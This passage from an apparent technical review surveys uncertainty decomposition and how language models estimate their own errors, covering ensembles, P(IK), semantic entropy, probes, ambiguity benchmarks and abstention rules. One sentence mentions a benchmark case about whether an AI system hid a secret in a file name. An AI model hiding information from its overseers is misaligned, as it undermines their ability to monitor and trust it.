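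If the training source contains no information about J, the first term is zero. The second term cannot be negative, so more examples from that source cannot lower epistemic uncertainty on average, and they may raise it. Suppose J and the outcome are independent fair coin tosses, and a sensor shows only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict the outcome, so the learner's 1 bit of uncertainty is all noise. After the reading, the outcome is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but anyone who knew J could work it out, so that 1 bit is now epistemic uncertainty.

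Total entropy is 1 bit both times, so the learner's predictions have not become worse. New data never raise total entropy on average, so any average rise in the epistemic term comes with at least as large a fall in the noise term.

A Gaussian process test showed the same effect. Young used two hypotheses that were identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training data lay, but differed in how much the function varied outside that range. At x = 4, the average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra points made each hypothesis's forecast at x = 4 more precise, so the two forecasts were easier to tell apart. They gave no evidence about which hypothesis was right. At x = 8, the predicted rise was too small to measure.

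This result also gives a test, because familiar data must carry some information about the hidden variable if epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as they accumulate. Young compared 8,000 simulated datasets of 2 points with 8,000 of 24 points. The test detected a fall in all ten runs where the data could distinguish the hypotheses and in none of the ten where they could not. Finding no fall doesn't prove that the data are useless, because the decline may be slow. The test also requires a known set of hypotheses or another reliable way to measure epistemic uncertainty.

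### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

An ensemble's disagreement is not reliable enough for that purpose. Young tested ensembles of eight small networks on the version of the problem with 10% label noise. Each network trained on many simulated cases, each with its own J, to predict the label at input 1 from 12 labels at input 0. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

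The estimate collapsed because training brought all eight networks to the same forecast, 0.5 in every case, which minimizes log loss. If the networks had been samples from the posterior over J, about half would have predicted 0.1 and the rest 0.9, and their disagreement would have given the correct value. A well-trained network's forecast is already an average over J, so differences between random starts carry no information about J.

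This result applies to networks that learn from many simulated tasks, such as the prior-data fitted networks described earlier. Young's second result covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. For example, if the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example with input (1, 0), changing w₂ does not affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its random starting value. If the starting values have variance α², the ensemble's predictions at (0, 1) also have variance α².

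Under a prior with variance τ² on each weight, the correct posterior variance at (0, 1) is τ², so the ensemble's estimate is (α/τ)² times the correct one. If the starting values are ten times as spread out as the prior, the estimate is 100 times the correct variance. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the disagreement matched the predicted initialization noise with a median error of 1.9%. The disagreement equalled the true epistemic uncertainty only when α equalled τ.

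Osband and colleagues showed earlier that ensembles can sample from the posterior if their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. Ordinary ensembles meet neither condition. Young suggests that they fall somewhere between the two cases, but the theorems do not give the size of the error for a typical deep network.

### Why conditioning on all the data is not enough

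An error estimate based on the whole training set still cannot use information that the set lacks. The exact posterior in Young's problem uses every example and forecasts an excess risk of 0.25 at input 1 under squared loss. This forecast is correct, but only because the prior includes the hidden bit.

Suppose a second learner assumes that labels at input 1 are fair coin tosses, like those at input 0. Both learners assign the training data a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, so no amount of this data favours one over the other. Both also predict 0.5 at input 1, but the first attributes all of its uncertainty there to ignorance, while the second attributes it all to noise and so has no reason to look for a label.

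An error predictor would have the same difficulty, because every loss in its training set comes from input 0. A density estimate would show that input 1 is unfamiliar, which is a useful warning, but not whether labels there follow a rule or are random.

Some researchers want a separate category for doubts about whether the analyst has chosen adequate variables, categories and models. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the training data and the situation where people use the model should count as a separate source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classifies such a mismatch as epistemic, because it concerns whether what the model learned still applies.

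Calibration checks on familiar data do not help either. At input 0, the forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, so recalibrating the model would not change it. Even at input 1, the forecast would look calibrated in a test that combined many separate cases, because J is 1 in half of them. Within any one case without label noise, all the labels at input 1 are the same, and the forecast is off by 0.5 on each. Labels from input 1 would expose this error, but the first one would also reveal J. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that most uncertainty quantification methods are calibrated only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

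### Is the distinction a modelling choice?

Young separates noise from epistemic uncertainty and divides only the latter. Other researchers question the distinction between the two. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this view, uncertainty about coin B is epistemic for someone who can toss it and aleatory for someone who cannot.

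The best argument for this view is that it makes the labels useful for deciding where more work could help. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes the distinction as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, discusses the example of a chatbot that can ask questions. While the chatbot can still ask the user for details, its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible. The same uncertainty becomes irreducible once the chatbot decides to stop asking, and reducible again if it comes up with another question.

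However, two analysts can label the same risk differently. A review of earthquake-hazard methods from the National Academies Press objected that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depended on which models the analysts chose. It also found that the guidance under review gave no clear rationale for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Replacing the two categories

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the distinction entirely because, they argue, researchers use its two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty", for instance, can mean any of these quantities, which can all differ: the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the test data, the average entropy of a model's hypotheses, or the entropy that would remain in its predictions after unlimited data.

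They start instead from a decision and its loss function. Like Sale and colleagues, they measure uncertainty, h, by the lowest expected loss achievable under the model's own beliefs. They then specify a policy π for collecting data and define

reducible uncertainty = h(now) − E[ h(after unlimited data collected under π) ]

In Young's problem under squared loss, the reducible uncertainty is 0 if the policy π collects labels only at input 0 and 0.25 if it includes input 1. This approach is useful because it makes explicit the loss, the learning method and the policy, all of which must be specified to determine how much uncertainty is reducible. It also works for non-Bayesian learning methods.

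Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a limited number of new examples. This usually means simulating the new data with the current model, so the estimate can be wrong if the model is. The second learner in the previous example would simulate fair coin tosses at input 1, so the estimated benefit of new examples there would be zero.

Their approach may also explain why mutual information works well in active learning despite being a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy. In their tests on simple models, it was a better estimate of how much information the next observation would give about the model's parameters. Active learners usually plan only a few labels ahead, so this short-run gain in information may matter more.

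In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) extend the idea from data to other resources, including computing time and model capacity. They trained classifiers on an artificial problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary between two classes. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more examples made it more accurate but also more uncertain, so a rise in uncertainty can be a sign of better learning. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. This excess looked like noise because more data would not have removed it, but using wider networks removed it.

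### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues object that published definitions contradict one another. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model in a chosen class, and others as the variance of the outcomes at each input. For the earlier straight line fitted to a curve, aleatoric uncertainty at x = 2 is 1.04 by the first definition and 0.04 by the second. Researchers using the first definition would therefore call the difference of 1 irreducible, while those using the second would call it epistemic.

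Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. For a learner that can toss only coin A, epistemic uncertainty about coin B is high if measured by distance from the training data, but zero if defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, acknowledges that its verbal descriptions of them are vague because the mathematical definitions disagree.

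Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "epistemic" and "aleatoric" as rough labels but ask researchers to state which source of uncertainty they mean and what task the estimate is for. They cite a survey of language generation that lists eleven sources, none of which fits neatly into either category.

### The argument that all noise is ignorance

A more radical objection is that aleatoric uncertainty does not exist. With complete measurements, a coin toss would be as predictable as the earlier die. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who used the term "Mind Projection Fallacy" for mistaking one's own ignorance for indecision in nature. Laplace took a similar view. According to *Randomness? What randomness?* (2019), he defined randomness within a deterministic world, so its opposite was full knowledge.

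The statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and said that probability does not exist as an objective property. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends this position without assuming that the world is deterministic. Even if an event is truly random, the person predicting it is uncertain, and a probability describes that person's degree of belief.

These arguments count against treating noise as a fact about nature, but not against defining it relative to the inputs a predictor observes. Laplace himself thought people would always be infinitely far from the all-knowing intelligence he imagined.

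### Why the distinction may be indispensable

Alamri and colleagues also report a 2026 defence of the distinction by Sale and colleagues, who attribute its alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Young's theorem is compatible with this defence. It shows that two descriptions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both be right, but someone who drops one of them, "the part that vanishes with more training data", can still distinguish noise from ignorance.

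Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also have different physical sources. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. Engineers estimate the wind's long-term statistics from past measurements. More measurements improve those estimates but do not reduce the variation in the wind itself.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen let the modeller decide which uncertainties to call epistemic and which aleatoric, but they also give what may be the strongest reason to keep the distinction. Epistemic uncertainty shared by several events makes those events dependent. Suppose three backup pumps each have a 10% chance of failing in a flood. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if the 10% reflects doubt about whether their shared design works in a flood at all, the pumps will all work or all fail, and the chance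 that all three fail is 10%. Each pump's failure probability is the same in both cases, so looking at one pump's probability cannot reveal this hundredfold difference. Years of dry-weather records might not reveal it either, but testing the pumps together in a simulated flood could.

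## What language models can report about their own errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. An answer can be worded in many ways, so any one wording can have a very low probability even if it is correct, as the statements about the digits of π did.

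Further problems rule out most of the methods in earlier sections. A Gaussian process compares each new input with every training example, but a language model's training set can contain hundreds of billions of tokens. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that developers usually keep this data private even when they publish the weights. Training also produces only one set of weights, so there are no other hypotheses to compare it with.

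### Three questions behind one probability

Suppose a model's answer has a probability of 25%. The model may have divided its probability among four wordings of the same answer, four different answers that are all correct, or four guesses of which only one is correct. Only the last case means the model lacks the fact.

Variation in the next word is the easiest of the three to see. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast the openings "Vänern is" and "Vänern is the largest lake in". Many words could follow the first, however much the model knows about Swedish lakes. Few could follow the second, so a wide spread of probabilities there suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

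A question can also have several valid answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, where the only answer is insulin, with asking which drug treats type 2 diabetes, where several answers are correct. If a question is unclear, such as "When did the war end?", the model could ask the user which war they mean.

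### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested two ways of getting a model to assess itself. In the first, P(True), the model writes an answer. The researchers then ask it in a new prompt whether that answer is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as the estimated probability that the answer is correct. These estimates were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. With examples, the answers that a 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

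The second estimate, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and the model computes it before writing one. It takes three steps to train:

1. Sample 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Add an output head that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question.
3. Fine-tune the model so that the head predicts the share of right answers. If 20 of the 30 are right, the target is two thirds.

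P(IK) is thus an error head, as described earlier. Kadavath and colleagues measured it by AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model usually gets right scores higher than one it usually gets wrong, so random scores would give 0.5. A head trained only on trivia scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on filling in a passage's last word. Training on every task except the word problems raised the score on those problems to 0.75.

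The head can use only what the model's weights retain from its original training text, so it might learn which questions are hard in general rather than which ones this model can answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46, compared with 0.41 on the 826 that only model B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.41 and 0.48. The head therefore reflected some of what each model had learned, but the differences were small.

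Text in the prompt had a stronger effect on P(IK). For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the head had been trained only on questions without articles.

A high P(IK) does not always mean that the model knows the answer. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a random guess is right about three quarters of the time.

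A head of this kind also needs wrong answers to learn from, and a strong model gives few on easy questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by altering a model to make it uncertain about easy questions, training the head on the altered model, and then applying the head to the original model on hard questions. However, the head is then trained on internal states that differ from those it is later used on.

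In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to reply "yes" or "no" to whether it can answer a question accurately. They calculate the probability of "yes" at every layer and at each of the last few tokens, then average these values, giving the most weight to the last layer and last token. The method needs no training and only one pass through the question, and the model doesn't have to write an answer.

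With Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, the weighted average had a mean AUROC of 0.67 across three datasets, compared with 0.61 for the last layer and token alone. With a model of 3.8 billion parameters, averaging did not help. On mathematical word problems, the method took 0.3 seconds per question and scored 0.67. The probability of the finished answer scored slightly higher, 0.69, but took 25 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs worse than those that examine an answer. Like P(IK), it can use the training data only through the model's weights.

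### Entropy over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which deals with different wordings directly by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The method samples several answers to a question, uses another model to judge which ones share a meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "The capital is Paris" three times and "It's Paris" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the entropy over meanings is zero. If the samples had contained three different cities in the same proportions, both entropies would be 1.57 bits.

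The method uses only the model's outputs, so it gives no direct information about which documents the model was trained on. It also cannot detect an error the model makes consistently. If all ten samples name the same wrong city, the entropy is zero. Aldomà and colleagues' main objection to current methods for language models is that most of them measure how consistent the answers are rather than whether they are correct.

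### Predicting what a larger model would know

Grouping answers by meaning does not show whether differences between them reflect ignorance or real variety. To separate the two, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model was uncertain about the next token and the larger one was almost certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were uncertain, they counted it as noise.

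They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal state, to predict which case applied. The trained probe does not need the larger model. The text came mostly from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, so the larger model could not have memorised it. To stop the probe from relying on the small model's entropy, they compared only tokens for which that entropy was similar. They also balanced the data so that the preceding token did not indicate which case applied.

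With Meta's LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without retraining, the probe scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on multilingual parliamentary debates and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. These tests left out tokens for which the larger model's certainty was intermediate. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from 85% to about 75%.

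Models in the same family share training data, so the probe learns roughly what a bigger model could extract from the same kind of text. This gives the probe more information about the training data than the other methods have. But if a fact is so rare that neither model has learned it, both are uncertain and the uncertainty is wrongly labeled "noise".

### Feeding an answer back into the prompt

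In the earlier example, seeing one toss of coin B, which has either two heads or two tails, was enough to predict the next toss with certainty, while seeing a toss of the fair coin A didn't change the forecast. Two methods apply this test to language models by putting an answer in the prompt and measuring how much the forecast changes.

Ahdritz and colleagues' method works on single tokens. For each likely next token, they append the token to the prompt, add a document separator, and repeat the original prompt. The model should then copy that token if it lacks the fact, but keep its probabilities spread out if many continuations are valid.

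A small transformer behaved this way when trained on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with answers redrawn at random each time. It copied only on the questions with fixed answers. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the test predicted a larger model's certainty with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for LLaMA's own entropy. The test failed with the open Pythia models, where its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54.

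Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a similar test for whole answers in 2024. Their prompt states that one answer to the question is, for example, metformin, and then asks the question again. Independent correct answers to the same question would not influence each other, so any dependence between the model's successive answers should come from ignorance. They measure this dependence by the mutual information between answers:

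I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) · log [ p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) · p(y₂)) ]

Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to each of two drugs. The mutual information is zero if those probabilities stay the same whichever drug the prompt mentions, and 0.53 bits if the model moves to 90% for the drug mentioned.

Training on paired answers, described earlier, uses the same calculation, but its model learns from real pairs of independent answers. An ordinary language model learns from documents, in which a second statement of a fact usually agrees with the first. It may therefore repeat an answer because the prompt contains it, whether or not it has learned the correct one. Tomov and colleagues object that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading prompts. A model that is firmly wrong also would not change its prediction, so its estimated ignorance would be zero.

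### Gradients without the training data

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier estimate the posterior variance from a single set of weights. Let g be the gradient of the answer's probability p, meaning how much p changes when each weight changes slightly. If Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights, then for small changes

Var(p) ≈ gᵀΣg

The training data determine Σ, but Σ is too large to compute and the data are usually unavailable. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore replace Σ with the identity matrix, which treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others. The epistemic estimate becomes ‖g‖², the sum of the squared gradients, and the noise estimate is p(1 − p). For an answer of several tokens, they use the average token probability.

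The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example at (1, 0). Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. The correct posterior variance is 0.038 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), but the squared gradient is 1 at both, so it does not show which input was in the training set.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that ignoring the training data is safer than guessing at it. They fine-tuned a small text model on newsgroup posts and estimated Σ from all the topics, then from one group of topics at a time. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which ignores the training data, gave almost the same ranking of test posts as the full estimate, with a correlation of 0.979. Estimates from a single group had lower correlations, from 0.920 to 0.962, and made the model look too certain about that group's topics. A sample from all four groups gave a more even estimate than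 the identity matrix, so representative training data would still help.

They then tested how well several estimates predicted whether four language models correctly answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Noise estimate, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
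| Squared gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Noise estimate and squared gradient together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The squared gradient was close to chance on trivia, so a model can make factual errors even when its answers are not sensitive to its weights. Combining the squared gradient with the noise estimate gave the best result on misconceptions and took at most 1/46 of the baselines' computing time. But results varied widely between models, and a classifier trained on three models' estimates did no better than chance on the fourth. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for judging individual answers.

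### When several answers are valid

Tomov and colleagues explain why many of these methods work on ordinary trivia and fail elsewhere. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and p\* the true one. If only one answer is correct, p\* puts all its probability there and the excess risk under log loss is

−log p(correct answer)

High entropy then guarantees a high excess risk, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot assign much of it to the correct answer. For example, if a model assigns 25% to each of four answers, its excess risk is 2 bits, whichever answer is correct.

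Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is below 0.286 bits, one answer has a probability of at least 95%. The excess risk is at most 0.07 bits if that answer is correct and at least 4.3 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss therefore cannot often be wrong when it is this confident. For example, if its average loss is 0.5 bits and it is this confident on 80% of questions, at most 15% of its confident answers can be wrong.

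Neither guarantee holds when several answers are valid. A forecast that gives four answers 25% each has an excess risk of zero if all four are equally likely, and 2 bits if only one is correct. As with coins A and B, we cannot tell the two cases apart from the forecast alone. Ensembles have the same problem. When each member is certain of a different answer, the members disagree as much as possible, but their average forecast is exactly right if those answers are equally likely.

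To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They took two existing collections of questions with several answers and counted how often each answer occurred with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. They used another model to check that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or probabilities of about 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from another large text collection gave similar distributions.

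The six models tested have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across these models. A score is the probability of ranking two questions correctly by excess risk. The ensemble combined three different language models, and the probes learned to predict excess risk from a model's internal state.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
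| Entropy over meanings | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Feeding answers back | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA\*, most scores were close to chance, including those of the method Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed for questions with several answers. The scores fell as the true distribution became more spread out. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates tended to be higher where the excess risk was lower.

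On TriviaQA, the entropy and the excess risk are both computed from the same distribution p, which makes them more likely to agree. When Grünefeld and colleagues instead tested entropy over meanings against whether the answer was correct, it scored only 0.55, though with different models. On the other two datasets, a model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question has a high excess risk because its probabilities do not match the Wikipedia counts, even though its answer is always correct. The test therefore shows that the methods cannot measure the distance from p\*, which is a harder task than detecting false answers.

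### Unclear questions and newer models

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports on a later test that used 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has one answer. The second asks for any one of several valid answers, and each of them counts as correct. The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it, and only asking for clarification counts as correct.

The researchers compared 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method on how well it chose which answers to discard, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect order. Entropy over meanings scored 0.59 on questions with one answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and unclear questions. Confidence that the models stated in words scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 on the same three sets. The drops from the first set are large, but the methods remained better than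 chance.

The two kinds of ambiguity caused opposite errors. When a question had several valid answers, the models spread their probability among them, so correct answers looked uncertain. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so the uncertainty looked low. *Why Don't You Know?* also includes a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only the models' text. Performance fell in the same way, so the problem persists in newer models than those in which researchers first found it.

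*MAQA* (2024), an earlier study that introduced one of the datasets Tomov and colleagues adapted, reports a similar difference between the two kinds of ambiguity. The drop was much larger on MAQA's multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous mainly because of their wording.

Some researchers now try to identify the source of the uncertainty separately. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second language model to judge whether several answers to the same question differ because the question is unclear, because knowledge is missing, or both. Clarifying the questions labelled unclear greatly reduced the uncertainty, which suggests the labels were useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that adding a measure of ambiguity to an uncertainty estimate helps predict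 errors. But learning that measure requires questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many fields do not have.

### How often the training data mention a fact

None of these methods checks what the training data contain about a question, although there is evidence that this matters. Tomov and colleagues cite earlier studies by Kandpal, Mallen and others in which models did better on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. In Tomov and colleagues' own data, the average excess risk fell as the number of matching passages rose from about one to a thousand.

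Part of that fall may come from the method, because the same counts define p\*. For rare facts, p\* is estimated from only a handful of passages, and that imprecision would add to their apparent excess risk. The counts also came from Wikipedia, because the models' training data were not public.

For a language model, a count of relevant passages would serve the same purpose as the density feature in DEUP. Tomov and colleagues used counts to build their datasets, not to predict errors, but the tools for counting exist. They checked their figures by searching RedPajama, an open collection of training text, with an index called infini-gram. Like density, a count would not show whether the evidence was right, so a popular misconception could have a very high count.

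### Measuring the excess risk of current models

The newest test calculates p\* instead of estimating it from text. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates three kinds of case: whether a journal accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debts, and whether an AI system has hidden a secret in a file name. In each simulation, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts. A short memo reveals only some of those facts, and averaging over the rest gives the exact probability of the outcome. For one company, described as having strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, the probability of default is 12.3%.

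The models do not see the rule, but they can learn from example memos with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, eight built for decisions and eight general text generators, and gave each 25 examples per test case. Because the true probabilities are known, they could compute each model's excess risk directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest excess risk on paper acceptance, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two.

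This comparison scores the forecasts, not the models' estimates of how wrong those forecasts are. Extra examples improved the forecasts of Jev, one of the decision models, for papers and companies, but made little difference for the hidden secrets.

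## Deciding when to distrust an output

Someone with a model's output and an estimate of its uncertainty can use the output, discard it, ask a better-informed source, or collect data and retrain the model. Whether to use or discard the output depends on the total expected loss, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether noise or ignorance caused it. Whether to ask or collect data depends on the epistemic part of that loss, because neither removes noise if the inputs stay the same.

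### Chow's rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the classical rule for when a classifier should abstain. Suppose abstaining incurs a fixed loss ε, and let T(x) be the expected loss of the classifier's prediction at x. Chow's rule is to predict if T(x) ≤ ε and to abstain otherwise.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, T(x) is one minus the probability of the predicted outcome. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000 and a referral to a specialist costs $300. Then ε is 0.3, and the classifier should answer only if its top probability is at least 70%.

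The original rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, so all of T(x) is noise. A Bayesian learner can apply the rule to its predictive distribution, in which case T(x) also includes the learner's ignorance.

### Abstaining on regret

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Vojtech Franc and Jakub Paplhám penalize a prediction only for its regret, the loss that better knowledge would have avoided. The expected regret at an input is the excess risk. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty δ.

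Let E(x, D) be the regret the learner expects at x, averaged over its posterior after seeing the data D. Predicting costs E(x, D) on average and abstaining costs δ, so the best rule is to predict if E(x, D) ≤ δ. Under squared loss and log loss, E(x, D) is the epistemic term of the earlier decompositions. If each wrong answer costs 1, it is

E(x, D) = average over hypotheses of the top probability − top probability of the average forecast

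The expected regret is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for coin A, which is fair, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for coin B, which has either two heads or two tails. The total expected loss is 0.5 for both coins. With a threshold of 0.3, Chow's rule abstains on both coins, while the regret rule abstains only on coin B.

The regret rule accepts a 50% error rate on coin A because nobody could do better. This makes sense when the alternative to predicting is to ask someone who knows the coin, but it would be a strange policy for someone who only wants to avoid errors. The table gives the expected loss of each option if the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 0.3 for abstaining.

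| Option | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then guess | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best choice is to abstain on coin A and ask about coin B. In general, the loss from predicting is the noise plus the regret, and the loss from asking is the noise plus the fee, so asking is better than predicting exactly when the regret exceeds the fee.

This comparison assumes the expert sees the same inputs as the model. An expert with more information, such as a doctor who has the patient's history, can also remove noise, so asking the expert may help even when regret is low.

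A user who decides to collect data instead needs to know whether more data from the usual source would help. If that source supplies only tosses of coin A, the expected regret on coin B stays at 0.5, and the money is better spent on finding a new source.

Franc and Paplhám tested the regret rule on simulated cubic curves, averaging over 3,000 trials. Training inputs clustered around zero, and the noise variance rose from 1.5 at x = −2 to 4.1 at x = 2. They compared the rule with one based on total uncertainty and one based on a single maximum-likelihood fit. For each rule, they measured the average regret on accepted inputs over all possible thresholds.

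The regret rule had the lowest average regret at every training-set size. With little data, the rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because ignorance made up most of the total. As the dataset grew, noise became most of the total, and that rule increasingly rejected noisy inputs on which the model was already close to optimal. The test favoured the regret rule, because the learner was given the correct prior and noise level, and success was measured by regret, which the rule minimises. Franc and Paplhám left applications to real data for future work.

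### Limiting both errors and regret

A user may want to limit the error rate and the regret at once. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that the rule accepting the most inputs within both limits has the form

(1 − λ) · noise + λ · regret ≤ τ

where λ is between ½ and 1. Chow's rule corresponds to λ = ½ and the regret rule to λ = 1. The weight on regret is never the smaller one, because regret counts towards both limits while noise counts only towards the error rate.

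The choice of λ matters only if noise and regret rank inputs differently. In the earlier example, young and old patients had the same excess risk but very different noise. The regret rule would treat both groups alike, while a rule with any smaller λ would reject the old patients first.

On many existing datasets, the difference between avoiding total loss and avoiding regret is hard to see. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* compares fourteen methods on images with several human labels each. On CIFAR-10H, where most of the networks' loss was regret, ranking the methods by how well they avoided total loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they avoided regret (correlation 0.96). On Treeversity#6, a set of plant images, regret was only 23% of the loss for networks trained on the full distribution of human answers, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

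On the two datasets where total loss and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's noise and regret estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal rule than the better estimate alone. Yet these are the cases where separate estimates should be most useful.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another task. The best score for it is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones, which does not depend on the loss or on the model's predictions. On CIFAR-10H, how well a method detected unfamiliar images correlated only weakly with how well it identified regret. The correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. Detection results alone are therefore little evidence of how well a method identifies regret.

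### The gap to an ideal abstainer

Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal abstainer that makes the same predictions but answers every input it gets right before any it gets wrong. If a fraction a of all predictions are right and the abstainer answers a fraction c of the inputs, its accuracy on those inputs is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c otherwise. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the ideal accuracy is 100% when it answers 80% of the inputs and 89% when it answers 90%.

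The gap between the ideal and actual accuracy has five possible causes in their analysis:

- noise in the outcomes
- a model too simple to learn the best predictions
- a confidence score that puts right and wrong predictions in the wrong order
- a small test set, which makes the measured accuracy imprecise
- incomplete training, or a change in the data after training

If outcomes are noisy, no real classifier can fully match an ideal one that abstains exactly when it would be wrong. On tosses of coin A, the ideal classifier would abstain on half the tosses and get the rest right, while abstaining based on any real score would leave accuracy at 50%.

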